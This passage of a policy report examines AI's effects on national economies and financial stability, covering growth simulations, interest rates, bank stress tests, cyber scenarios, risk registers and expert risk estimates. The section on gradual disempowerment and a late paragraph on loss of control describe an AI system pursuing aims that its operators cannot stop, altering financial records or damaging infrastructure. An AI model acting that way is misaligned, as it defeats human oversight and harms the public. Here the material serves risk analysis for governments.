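In a BIS bulletin, Gambacorta and colleagues simulated AI's effect on output in 70 countries, 23 advanced and 47 emerging or developing. They assumed that AI would raise US productivity growth by 0.5% a year for ten years, then scaled the effect for other countries according to how exposed their industries are to AI and how prepared each country is to use it. Output rose in every country, but the average gain was more than two percentage points larger in advanced economies. When they halved each country's preparedness gap with the US, the difference shrank to less than one point.

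The simulation is useful for comparing countries but not for estimating the size of AI's effect, because the 0.5% figure is an assumption. It also assumes that everyone foresees the change perfectly and that total employment stays the same. Workers who leave mining and farming, for instance, find jobs in construction and healthcare. These assumptions rule out the layoffs and defaults that a financial authority most needs to study.

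The simulation may also overstate the effect of preparedness. An earlier study, *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2025), compared growth across 16 industries in 56 economies and found larger short-run gains where industries were more exposed to AI and countries were better prepared for it. But prepared countries are also rich, with better schools, courts and credit. If those advantages are what help firms use AI, a poor country would gain less from building data centres than the simulation implies.

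**Countries that own AI firms or supply them** gain from profits and rising share prices as well as from using AI. South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore have earned more from exports as prices for chips and related goods rose, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. But these gains are concentrated. Five companies accounted for 43% of South Korea's export earnings in the first quarter of 2026, up from 27% two years earlier, so a fall in AI investment would reduce its exports and tax revenue at the same time.

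**Countries that import AI** can still become more productive, but they pay foreign companies for the models and equipment, and rising equipment prices have made this more expensive. Their governments also have less to tax. If, in the earlier example, two of the five percentage points that workers lose go to a foreign AI company instead of local owners, and the state cannot tax that income, the revenue loss rises from 0.7% to about 1% of GDP.

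**Poorer countries** tend to gain less because more of their people do farming and other physical work that language models barely affect. They can still lose jobs quickly. Gambacorta and colleagues point to early damage in call centres and outsourcing firms in India and the Philippines, which earn foreign currency by doing office work for richer countries. Many other workers in poorer countries have informal jobs and no unemployment benefits, so their families bear the loss instead of the state.

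A fall in foreign earnings can also weaken the currency. If a country owes foreign-currency debt worth 40% of its GDP and its currency loses 10% of its value, the debt rises to about 44% of GDP without any new borrowing. The G7 panel of Videgaray and colleagues warned that a divide between leading and lagging countries could cause large capital flows and exchange-rate swings. *Heterogeneity in the effects of AI across countries* (Gambacorta, 2026) argues that better infrastructure, skills and institutions would help emerging economies catch up. However, outsourcing contracts can end within a month, well before a country could make these improvements, which take years.

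### What interest rates reveal

A 2024 paper by Chow and co-authors argues that if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should already be high. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow, and people who expect AI to kill them also have little reason to save. Both expectations therefore push up real rates. Kerbl finds this argument convincing.

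The growth model behind the Korinek and Suh scenarios can be used to estimate how much faster growth could raise interest rates. With their parameters, the return on capital after depreciation equals 4% plus twice the growth rate of consumption, so it is 8% at 2% growth and 40% at the 18% growth of the AGI scenarios. Government bonds are safer than the capital in the model and pay much less, but the difference between the two cases is still informative. Even a 10% chance that growth would jump from 2% to 18% in a particular year should add nearly three percentage points to the interest rate for that year.

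When Kerbl wrote, interest rates were far too low for investors as a whole to have been expecting transformative AI soon. This is evidence only of what investors expected, and they can be wrong. The few who did expect a transformation could not move the whole bond market, and many of them probably bought AI shares instead of betting against bonds.

The argument also assumes that savers expect to share in the gains, since one household owns everything in the model. In reality, a worker who expects AI to take her job may save more, which lowers interest rates. Aldasoro and colleagues note that fear of displacement could restrain household spending in this way. If workers fear job losses while investors expect a boom, the two effects could partly cancel out, and rates would look normal even though both groups expected a great change.

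A rise in rates would be equally hard to interpret. The Bank of England suspects that AI companies' heavy borrowing is already pushing rates up, and public debt can also raise them. An assessor could instead compare real rates on inflation-protected government bonds that mature in different years. Heavy borrowing for data centres should raise real rates most in the next few years, while a widespread belief in AGI by the mid-2030s should raise them most for the years around that date. Even a clear pattern would be a weak signal compared with direct evidence of what AI can do, and a government that waited for bond yields to rise before acting would already be paying more to borrow.

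### A state that no longer needs its workers

Because taxes on work fund the state, governments have a practical reason to keep their people healthy, educated and employed. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could remove that reason without any sudden takeover or malfunction.

The paper argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, armies need soldiers, and governments need taxpayers and officials. If AI does more of this work at a lower cost, competition pushes each institution to rely on people less. A government funded by the profits of AI companies has less to lose if its citizens are poor or go on strike. AI could also staff its police and ministries, so the government would no longer need the cooperation of officials who might refuse an unjust order. Wealthy AI companies could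 speed up this process by influencing laws and public debate. The paper compares this with states that are funded by oil and have less need of their citizens' consent.

Pensioners are a counterexample. They pay little tax on work, but democratic governments spend heavily on them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that votes count only while people in courts, ministries and armies enforce the result, and AI might take those jobs too.

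The comparison with oil is also disputed. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) studied countries over long periods and found that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. This weakens the claim that a state stops serving its people as soon as it can do without their taxes. But oil states still need human soldiers, police and officials, so their history cannot show what would happen to a state that needed none of them.

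Another objection is that people could use AI to defend their own interests, provided that it reliably did what they asked. For example, it could help voters understand a budget or expose corruption. This depends on who controls the strongest systems, because an AI system that does what a ministry or company asks does not necessarily serve the people whom that ministry or company no longer needs.

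Governments can also choose who owns the new wealth. If citizens held shares in AI companies, directly or through a public fund like Norway's, they would keep an income that did not depend on their work. A future government could still take the fund away, so the fund would need legal protection while voters still had the power to insist on it.

A country can use its accounts to track labour's share of tax revenue. In the tax example, labour supplies 75% of the revenue from the two taxes. In the Korinek and Suh model with the same tax rates, that share falls from 79% to 47% even when investment keeps up and wages hold. The shift would not appear in unemployment figures, because everyone in the model still has a job.

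## Stress tests and crisis exercises

A stress test assesses whether a country's banks would survive one severe scenario. Economic models cannot do this, though they can estimate how far wages or output might fall. The Bank of England's *Stress testing* lists tests of whether banks, insurers or clearing houses could absorb heavy losses, system-wide exercises that follow a shock through a market or the whole financial system, and operational tests that deal with disruption such as cyber-attacks.

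### How a stress test works

A test of bank capital has five steps, illustrated here with the Bank of England's 2025 test.

1. The authority chooses a scenario. In 2025 it was a global supply shock that cut UK output by 5% and world output by 2%, according to FF News.
2. It translates the scenario into prices and defaults, or into outages if the test is operational. Tuahene (2025), in *UK banks able to support economy if house prices plummet*, reports a 28% fall in house prices, 8.5% unemployment and a base rate of 8%.
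3. The banks or the authority calculate the losses on each bank's loans and investments.
4. The authority adds the effects of other firms' reactions, such as fire sales. This is the hardest step, and simpler tests leave it out.
5. It compares the result with the capital each bank must keep and the cash it might have to pay out.

Suppose a bank has lent £500 billion and loses 40% of what a borrower owes when they default. In a normal year, 1% of its loans default, and its interest income covers the £2 billion loss. If AI destroys enough jobs and businesses to raise the default rate to 4%, the loss rises by £6 billion to £8 billion.

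The bank started with £45 billion of capital. Regulators compare capital with risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones. If that total is £300 billion, the extra losses cut the bank's capital ratio from 15% (45 ÷ 300) to 13% (39 ÷ 300), and the bank passes comfortably. By comparison, Barclays' ratio fell to 9.3% in the 2025 test, against a minimum of 7.2%, according to AJ Bell's *BoE eases capital requirements for UK banks after latest stress test*.

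But the calculation assumes that nobody else reacts. Suppose the bank also owns £40 billion of government bonds, which have a risk weight of zero. Hedge funds with losses elsewhere sell similar bonds, and the price falls by 10%. Meanwhile, other banks have suffered the same loan losses and cut their lending, so more businesses fail and the default rate reaches 6%.

| Stage | Further loss | Capital left | Capital ratio |
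|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | – | £45 billion | 15% |
| Defaults rise from 1% to 4% | £6 billion | £39 billion | 13% |
| Other investors' sales lower bond prices by 10% | £4 billion | £35 billion | 11.7% |
| Cuts in lending raise defaults to 6% | £4 billion | £31 billion | 10.3% |

The total loss is £14 billion, more than twice the loss in the test of one bank. Banks cut lending because it is sensible for each of them individually. A bank with £39 billion of capital that wanted to return to a capital ratio of 15% would have to reduce its risk-weighted assets to £260 billion, which means lending about £67 billion less. If every bank did this, sound companies could not renew their loans.

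Barclays' 9.3% also includes the effect of "management actions", the steps a bank would take to protect its capital, such as cutting dividends. If a bank sells assets or lends less, it improves its own result but worsens those of other banks.

A capital ratio does not show whether the bank has enough cash, either. If the bank can quickly raise only £80 billion but customers withdraw £100 billion, it fails even though it still has its £31 billion of capital.

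System-wide exercises try to capture these reactions by asking many kinds of firm what they would do in the same scenario and combining the answers. The Bank of England's first exercise showed that the market for sterling corporate bonds could suffer "a jump to illiquidity", in which sellers might suddenly find no buyers (Robinson, *Geopolitical Threats See Greater Risks To Outlook*). Its second covers private markets, including private credit, and has more than 40 participants (Reuters, *Bank of England tests resilience of private markets to severe global shock*, 2026).

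These exercises also produce data. Nathanaël Benjamin of the Bank of England told MPs in July that the private-markets exercise had yielded a unique set of data on exposures before anyone applied the shock (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Randall Kroszner, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, said participants also learn which trades are crowded, although gaps in the data remain.

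### The British dispute over AI stress tests

The Treasury Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise the finance ministry and the Bank of England, called for AI-specific stress tests in its report *Artificial intelligence in financial services* on 20 January 2026. It wanted the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to prepare firms for market shocks caused by automated systems, and accused regulators of a "wait and see" approach. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said she did not "feel confident that our financial system is prepared" for a major AI incident (Insurance Journal, *Britain Needs 'AI Stress Tests' for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say*, 2026). Witnesses had warned the committee about herding and about dependence on a few US technology companies. The committee cannot force regulators to act (HFW, a law firm, *AI in financial services*).

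Breeden replied for the Bank of England on 1 April. She agreed that stress tests were valuable for understanding AI but rejected the charge that the Bank was waiting to act. She said it was already analysing a range of economic outcomes from AI to inform its existing stress tests, adding AI to its cyber exercises and working on simulations of herding. She wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that created systemic risk, though this could change rapidly.

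Parliament published the letter on 16 April, nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos. Bruce (2026) reports in *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* that Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, had by then said Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open". Hillier welcomed the Bank's work "to some extent" but criticised the finance ministry, which had not yet used its powers over critical third parties.

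A calculation in the Bank of England's July report supports the Bank's approach. Its staff modelled a collapse in AI valuations in which US shares fall by 45% over six quarters and the extra interest that companies pay on their bonds rises by 3.5 percentage points. In this scenario, UK output falls by 2.2 percentage points. The report concludes that British banks had already shown in the 2024 and 2025 stress tests that they could survive worse. If an AI crash harms banks mainly through recession and falling markets, a general stress test can cover it without being labelled an AI test.

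This is the Bank's best argument, but it has limits. In the AI scenario, the markets for UK and US government bonds keep working well, and the report acknowledges that the consequences could have been more significant if they had not. In the worked example, the bank loses £4 billion from falling bond prices. The comparison also looks at the economy as a whole, whereas a bank that had lent heavily to data centres, or to funds that financed them, could suffer far more than its rivals in the same recession.

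The committee's best argument for testing now is that these exercises take a long time. The Bank announced its private-markets scenario in June 2026 and will finish the exercise in 2027. If it waits until banks widely use trading agents before designing a test, the agents could control large sums for a year or more before it has any results. Bailey told the MPs in July that trading by AI agents was still "more talk than actuality", which suggests that a test now would rest largely on guesswork. But he also said the leading models are replaced every two or three months, so the situation could change quickly. That turnover is also a reason to base a test on a type of behaviour, such as simultaneous selling, rather than on one product.

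By October, the Bank of England was considering AI as one of several options for its next system-wide exercise but had not made a decision, according to *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. An AI exercise would fit the policy in the Bank's *Stress testing major UK banks and building societies*, which reserves exploratory exercises for structural and emerging risks that have little to do with the ordinary financial cycle.

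In November the Bank went further on cyber risk, planning a scenario involving the most advanced AI for its 2027 operational stress test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). This meets only part of the demand, because the committee had asked for tests of market shocks.

The current private-markets exercise already includes some AI disruption. In its scenario, a geopolitical shock interrupts supplies of technology hardware and causes a deep global recession (Milliken, 2026). AI valuations also fall and AI development slows (Claims Journal). Because the exercise combines all these events, it cannot easily show how much of the damage comes from AI. To find out, the Bank would have to run the scenario again without the fall in AI valuations.

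### Results from other countries

The large US and euro-area tests below did not centre on AI, but they show what each authority can already measure.

| Exercise | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, AI crash, 2026 | US shares fall 45% | UK output falls 2.2 percentage points, less than in earlier bank tests |
| Bank of England, bank capital, 2025 | UK output falls 5%, house prices fall 28% | All the major lenders passed |
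| Bank of England, private markets, 2026–27 | Shares fall 35%, UK output falls 4% | Due in 2027 |
| Federal Reserve, bank capital, 2025 | US shares fall 50%, unemployment reaches 10% | All 22 banks passed, and their combined capital ratio fell from 13.4% to 11.6% |
| European Central Bank, cyber recovery, 2024 | An attack gets past 109 banks' defences and damages their core databases | Banks had recovery plans, but many needed to improve them |

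Share prices fell further in the US test than in the Bank of England's AI scenario, so the result gives some reassurance about an AI crash. It gives less reassurance about private credit funds and insurers, which the test did not cover directly. The European Central Bank's exercise assessed how banks would restore their services and set no pass mark for capital. It required 28 of the banks to carry out a real recovery test.

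Japan's Financial Services Agency has held a yearly cyber drill called Delta Wall since 2016, and about 170 financial institutions took part in 2024. Such drills can include small banks that would never undergo a capital stress test.

### Testing for outages and attacks

The Bank of England has run operational stress tests alongside its capital tests, starting with a pilot. Firms take part voluntarily and describe how they would respond to a hypothetical disruption. The Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* summarises the results.

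The scenario for the 2022 test was corrupted data in a retail payment system. The test found that, besides looking for another way to send the payments, banks should plan to reduce the harm to customers, for instance by lending them money. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee used the results to revise its limit on disruption to payments.

The 2024 test covered services that financial firms provide to one another. It showed that firms need to understand what happens when they disconnect from shared infrastructure. In the earlier example of six banks, the decision to disconnect stopped more payments than the criminals did. The test also clarified that banks may give priority to payments that matter for financial stability and still comply with the FCA's rules on treating customers fairly.

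The 2026 test covers the failure of a cloud company, and the Bank will publish its findings in summer 2027. If the 2027 test follows the same timetable, the findings on advanced AI will appear in summer 2028, more than two years after the Mythos announcement. Firms that take part will learn the findings earlier than the many that do not.

The Bank's July report describes three ways in which AI-enabled attacks could develop, which could serve as a starting point for other countries' tests.

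| Scenario | Attackers | Defenders | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | Their tools improve slowly, and few attackers get them | They repair flaws before attackers can exploit them at scale | Constant urgent updates cause outages, and firms depend on a few AI companies for defence |
| Middle case | Their tools improve but cannot reliably defeat strong defences | Large firms adapt, while smaller suppliers fall behind | The failure of a shared supplier, power grid or telecom network disrupts many firms |
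| Worst case | They soon get powerful tools, through leaks or open models | The number of known but unrepaired flaws rises sharply | Attacks on several firms at once disrupt payments, trading and settlement |

The autumn's attacks with cheap AI tools suggest that the best case is optimistic, but the worst case had not occurred, since good security practice would still have stopped nearly all of the attacks. Even in the best case, every country has reason to test whether its banks can install many more updates without causing outages.

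### Following payments through a network

Network analysis starts with records of who pays whom, while a stress test relies on what banks expect to do. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee used network analysis in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, a study that began at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They called it a "pre-mortem" because it examines a failure before it happens.

"Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System: A Pre-Mortem Analysis" uses data on payments between US banks to simulate an attack that leaves one large bank able to receive money but not send it. The bank then absorbs cash that others were counting on, which leaves some of them with unusually little at the end of the day. In the simulations, disabling any one of the five most active banks affected 38% of the network on average. The share was higher on some days and in regions where a few banks dominate.

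If banks then respond to the uncertainty by holding on to their cash, the payments they fail to make could exceed 2.5 times the country's daily output. The country would not necessarily lose that much production, because a payment that arrives a day late may do little harm. Banks also trade with one another constantly, so they move far more money each day than the economy produces.

The researchers also ran the calculation in reverse to find how small the source of a serious disruption could be. Attacks that began at banks with less than $10 billion in assets were enough to impair a significant part of the system, especially if the banks shared a supplier. Authorities that test only the largest banks could therefore miss where a crisis starts.

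The 38% figure would not apply to another country, or to the US in a different year, because it depends on how much spare cash banks hold. But any central bank that runs a payment system has the records to repeat the exercise. It could also simulate a simultaneous outage at all the banks that use one AI model or cloud company, if it knew which banks those were.

### Estimating the cost of a payments attack

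In 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies estimated what a major cyber-attack on a financial payment system would cost the wider economy if it disrupted businesses around the world. They compared output over the five years after the attack with what it would otherwise have been. The loss ranged from $2.2 trillion in the mildest version to $16 trillion in the most extreme, with a weighted average of $3.5 trillion. They also divided the average among countries. The last column below compares each country's loss with its output in 2023.

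| Country | Output lost over five years | Approximate share of one year's output |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $1.1 trillion | 4% |
| China | $470 billion | 2.6% |
| Japan | $200 billion | 5% |

Japan loses the largest share of its output, although the US loses the most in dollars. A finance ministry should therefore look at losses as a share of output as well as in total.

Lloyd's average of $3.5 trillion is much closer to the loss in the mildest version than in the most extreme one, so the extreme version can have a weight of no more than about 9%. A government that planned for the average would be unprepared for the extreme version, in which the loss is more than four times as large. Lloyd's has a commercial interest in the subject because its members sell cyber insurance, and the estimate can't be checked against a real attack because none of this size has occurred.

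Network analysis can show on which day and at which bank payments would start to fail, but it reveals little about the effects on shops and factories. The Lloyd's method covers the whole economy but depends on assumptions about how long payments would be down and how businesses would cope. A country could combine the two methods by using its own payment data to estimate how long a stoppage would last and how far it would spread, then feeding those estimates into an economic model.

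### Rehearsing a crisis

In a drill, staff have to make decisions under time pressure and with incomplete information. Drills have become more urgent as serious cyber incidents have increased. Britain's cyber agency counted more than 200 nationally significant incidents in 2025, up from 89 in 2024, according to Liz Oakes, a member of the Financial Policy Committee.

The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which brings financial firms and authorities together, runs Britain's main drills. Its AI taskforce has published two severe but plausible scenarios, in which attackers use new AI technology, that firms can use to test themselves. In October 2026 the group simulated the disruption of a global cloud company. Business Quarter reported that a separate exercise was planned for December to rehearse how the authorities would coordinate if several incidents involving advanced AI happened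 at once.

The Bank of England is also updating CBEST, a programme in which security specialists imitate real attackers and try to break into a firm's systems. These tests can reveal weaknesses that people would not think of in a discussion. But each test covers only one firm, whereas a drill can show that two banks rely on the same repair team.

Drills are most useful when they produce measurements. Suppose a bank plans to rebuild its payment records within 24 hours, but takes 60 hours in a drill. If the bank has enough cash to operate for 36 hours without incoming payments, the plan seemed safe, but the drill shows that the bank would run out of cash before it recovered. The supervisor then knows that the bank must either recover faster or arrange more emergency cash.

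### What the exercises leave out

Most stress test scenarios resemble past crises. In 2022 and 2023, the Federal Reserve's main scenarios combined a deep recession with very low short-term interest rates, as in 2008 and 2020. Silicon Valley Bank failed because rates rose. It was not yet due for a test, but these scenarios would have missed its main weakness. Stress tests could miss AI risks in the same way. In a typical scenario, unemployment rises and then falls as the economy recovers, but in some of the automation scenarios described earlier, wages never recover.

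A reverse stress test reduces this problem by starting with a serious loss and working back to what could cause it. The European Central Bank used this method in its 2026 test of geopolitical risk, asking 110 banks to identify events that would cut their capital ratios by at least three percentage points. For the bank in the worked example, three points is £9 billion. Its managers could ask which AI events would raise the default rate to 5.5%, or which combination of an outage, a fraud and a fall in bond prices would cost the same. They would still have to imagine the events, but they could not consider only those for which they already had data.

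Authorities also have reason to avoid alarming results, because announcing that a bank has failed a test could start a run. In July 2010, a test of 91 European banks found only seven short of capital. Ireland's two largest banks passed, yet four months later the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. Kroszner told MPs in July 2026 that most banks now pass British stress tests, which he presented as a sign of good risk management. He may be right, but mild scenarios could also produce a high pass rate. An authority can make its results more credible by fixing the scenario and the pass mark before it sees any bank's figures.

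Exercises also rarely take away the tools that responders rely on. The Bank of England's July report warns that firms may come to depend on a handful of AI companies to find and repair flaws. Suppose a bank discovers 300 flaws a week and can repair 360 with AI, but only 60 without it. If the AI service fails for a week, 240 flaws are left unrepaired. Once the service returns, the bank can repair only 60 more flaws a week than it discovers, so it needs four more weeks to catch up.

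October's cloud simulation resembles this problem, because many AI services run on the same clouds as the banks' own systems. A harder drill would also cut the power and the phone network. Staff would find out how long the generators last, whether they can reach the central bank without the internet, and whether anyone still knows how to do the AI's usual work by hand.

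## Expert estimates and national risk registers for unprecedented disasters

Before a country pays to prepare for losing its power, phones and AI at the same time, it needs some idea of how likely that is. It cannot calculate the likelihood from past frequencies because no such event has happened. Governments therefore ask experts to estimate it, and some publish the results in a national risk register, a ranked list of the emergencies they plan for.

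### How Britain scores its risks

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of an internal security assessment. It covers 95 risks, eight of which are linked scenarios. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 edition, a department or agency is responsible for each risk and estimates its likelihood and impact.

Officials begin by writing a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event after excluding highly unlikely extremes. Otherwise, they might compare the best case of one risk with the worst case of another, according to official guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). They must base the scenario on evidence such as intelligence, data or a historical precedent, which can come from abroad. For a national power failure, officials studied the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

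They then estimate the chance that the scenario will occur at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster (*A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, UK Government, 2026). Likelihood is scored in five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. Impact is scored from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic), based on the most severe consequences across seven areas, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. Panels from industry, charities and universities challenge the scores.

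A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen scores 5 for impact and falls in the 5–25% likelihood band over five years, or roughly 1–6% a year. A cyber-attack in the same band would have a yearly chance of about 2.5–13%, because its band covers only two years, so anyone comparing the two has to convert them to yearly chances first.

The scales also give little information about the most extreme events. A disaster with a one-in-600 chance falls in the same lowest band as one with a one-in-a-million chance, and a disaster that scores 5 gets the same score as one ten times worse. Leaving out extreme events can matter even more. Suppose an attack on payments has a 10% chance of costing £10 billion and a 0.1% chance of costing £2 trillion. The first possibility adds £1 billion to the expected loss and the second adds £2 billion, so a government that plans only for the first ignores two-thirds of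 the expected loss.

### Where AI appears

The register scores acute risks, which are sudden events. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, a continuing challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life, so AI has no score of its own. At each update, departments must show how AI and other chronic risks affect the acute ones. The guide's example is that AI makes cyber-attacks faster and lets less skilled people carry them out. The 2026 edition added a "digital resilience failure", based on lessons from the CrowdStrike outage, and two risks to data infrastructure.

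The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers AI alongside 25 other long-term risks. The government considered probability scores less effective for systemic and lasting risks, so it combined published research with workshops on possible futures and maps of how one risk affects another. The AI entry warns that automation could reduce income tax receipts and that AI could help people design bioweapons, commit fraud and mount more sophisticated cyber-attacks. These warnings are much broader than those in the 2023 register, which concerned misinformation and lost competitiveness, according to the BBC's *Future pandemic and extreme weather among key threats to UK*. The analysis gives a finance ministry a list of connections to investigate but does not estimate their size.

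In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include loss of control over AI. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the technology department's separate AI risk register already covered such scenarios. The public register therefore does not rank loss of control beside pandemics and power failures. The division between chronic and acute risks also fits AI poorly, because the release of an AI-designed pathogen would be as sudden as a terrorist attack. The existing pandemic scenario would cover many of the effects of such a release, but an estimate based on natural outbreaks could understate its likelihood.

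### The American assessment

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to report to Congress every ten years on global catastrophic risks over the next 30 years. Rare events look more important over a longer period. A disaster with a 5% chance of occurring in each five-year period has about a 26% chance of occurring at least once in 30 years.

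RAND, a research organisation, produced the first assessment for the department in October 2024. It covered six hazards: AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. RAND said AI could mainly make other catastrophes more likely or more severe, but warned that it could also destabilise governments, economies and critical infrastructure and leave people without control over their future. It considered the size of these risks highly uncertain. A ten-year cycle suits supervolcanoes but is too slow for AI, since Anthropic announced Mythos just 18 months after RAND finished its work.

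### What 272 experts estimated

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) quantified AI risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to weapons. They used a Delphi study, in which panel members answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

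For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this twice, first assuming that nobody added further AI safeguards, then assuming that governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The top level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of financial loss or an equivalent harm, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

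| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyber-attacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new safeguards, the average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With new safeguards, it was still above 10% for five risks, including inequality and unemployment, and above 5% for all 24.

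The experts also rated how vulnerable 14 sectors were. Finance was among the three most vulnerable, along with information and national security. It scored highly for fraud, security flaws in AI systems and failures of those systems. These ratings concern harm to financial firms, and the panel did not estimate whether the harm would spread and cause a crisis. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues state that it did not influence the results.

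A loss of $100 billion is enough to count as "catastrophic" here, though it is only about 0.1% of the world's yearly output and hurricanes Katrina, Harvey and Ian each cost more. Lloyd's mildest scenario for an attack on payments has a loss of $2.2 trillion, 22 times the threshold. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the researchers' own summary, argues that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". That argument is persuasive for a million deaths but much less so for the cost of a large hurricane, and the published averages do not separate the two.

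A government also cannot add the 24 figures together. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if they were all aspects of the same event. The categories overlap, since an AI-designed bioweapon could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapon. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the combined risk.

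### Who answers, and how far they agree

An average can differ greatly from what most experts believe. If eight experts put a risk at 5% and two put it at 85%, the average is 21%, close to the study's highest figure. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most over how much probability to give to catastrophe. Their 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 17–26%, indicates how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how far the experts as a group might be wrong.

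The choice of experts matters as much. Suppose a third of all AI specialists put a risk at 40% and the rest put it at 4%, for an average of 16%. If the more worried group is three times as likely to join a panel, the panel's average will be about 26%. Some members of the actual panel nominated themselves. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 took part. Experts also rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and people may study the dangers that worry them most. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

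General forecasters with good track records tend to give lower estimates than specialists. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament forecasts of a 0.01–0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. But at least one tournament defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths instead of one million, so the definition could explain much of the gap. Skilled forecasters also earn their reputations on questions that resolve within a few years, which is limited evidence that they can judge an unprecedented event.

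### Forecasts of AI capability

The panel answered before the advances of 2026. One member suggested that by 2030 the leading models might be able to complete 40–80 hour engineering tasks on their own, enough to sustain an attack on critical infrastructure. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, by the independent evaluator METR, reported that public models could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. That length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, models would reach 40 hours in about two months and 80 hours in less than six.

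Forecasters have also moved their dates earlier. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Nextgov/FCW reported the same month that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The two forecasts are not independent, since both groups follow much the same evidence and draw on people who chose to specialise in the subject. Still, the direction of the revisions matches what METR measured, and a government that relies on 2025 estimates is probably planning for weaker AI than it will face.

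These groups forecast what AI will be able to do. A finance ministry also needs to estimate the chance that such AI would cause a disaster. If the chance of superhuman AI by a certain date is 50%, and the chance that it then causes a disaster is 2%, the overall risk is 1%. If the chance of disaster is 20% instead, the overall risk is 10%. Tests of new models can improve the first estimate, but the chance of disaster depends on how well companies control their models and how well countries prepare.

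### How a disaster outside finance would reach it

A national power failure would disrupt finance fastest. According to the UK Government guide, everyone without a generator would lose power at once, and water, fuel distribution and communications would soon fail. Banks' data centres have generators, but most shops' card terminals do not. Customers' money would still be in the banks' records, but people could spend only the cash they had on hand. In a long outage, the data centres would also depend on fuel deliveries, which require working pumps and a way to pay drivers.

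An AI-assisted epidemic would take weeks to have the same effect. The British pandemic scenario already assumes that half the population falls ill. Payments kept working in 2020 because the power and the internet stayed on and many bank staff could work from home. An attacker could design a pathogen deadlier than Covid-19, or release a second one during the recovery. If too many engineers were ill or afraid to go to work, power and payments would fail too.

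Loss of control means that an AI system pursues aims its operators did not intend and they cannot stop it. Such a system could damage infrastructure or alter financial records. Shutting down cloud data centres to contain it could also halt payments by cutting off the banks that use them. Officials might have to choose between leaving the system running and stopping much of the economy.

Insurers would withdraw once they could no longer estimate their losses. Suppose a company insures a million lives for £100,000 each and normally pays 2,000 claims a year, or £200 million. An epidemic that killed an extra 1% of its customers would add £1 billion in claims. Reinsurers, which share large losses, would face similar claims from every other insurer. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers gave airlines seven days' notice that they would cancel much of their third-party cover for war and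 terrorism, and governments intervened to keep planes flying. Lenders often require insurance, so credit for ships, factories and houses could become unavailable.

Investors would also struggle to set prices. In August 2007 the bank BNP Paribas suspended three funds because it could not value their American mortgage investments. In March 2020 many British property funds stopped withdrawals after valuers warned that their valuations were uncertain. In a wider disaster, perhaps nobody would know which companies would still exist in a year. Banks would then be unable to calculate their capital, and the central bank could not tell which banks were solvent or how much to lend against their assets.

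The state would have to guarantee deposits, wages, insurance and loans, since nobody else could. According to the National Audit Office, British government support for banks peaked at £1.16 trillion during the 2008–09 crisis, most of it in guarantees. That was roughly three-quarters of Britain's annual output. People believed the government could pay, so it never had to pay most of that amount.

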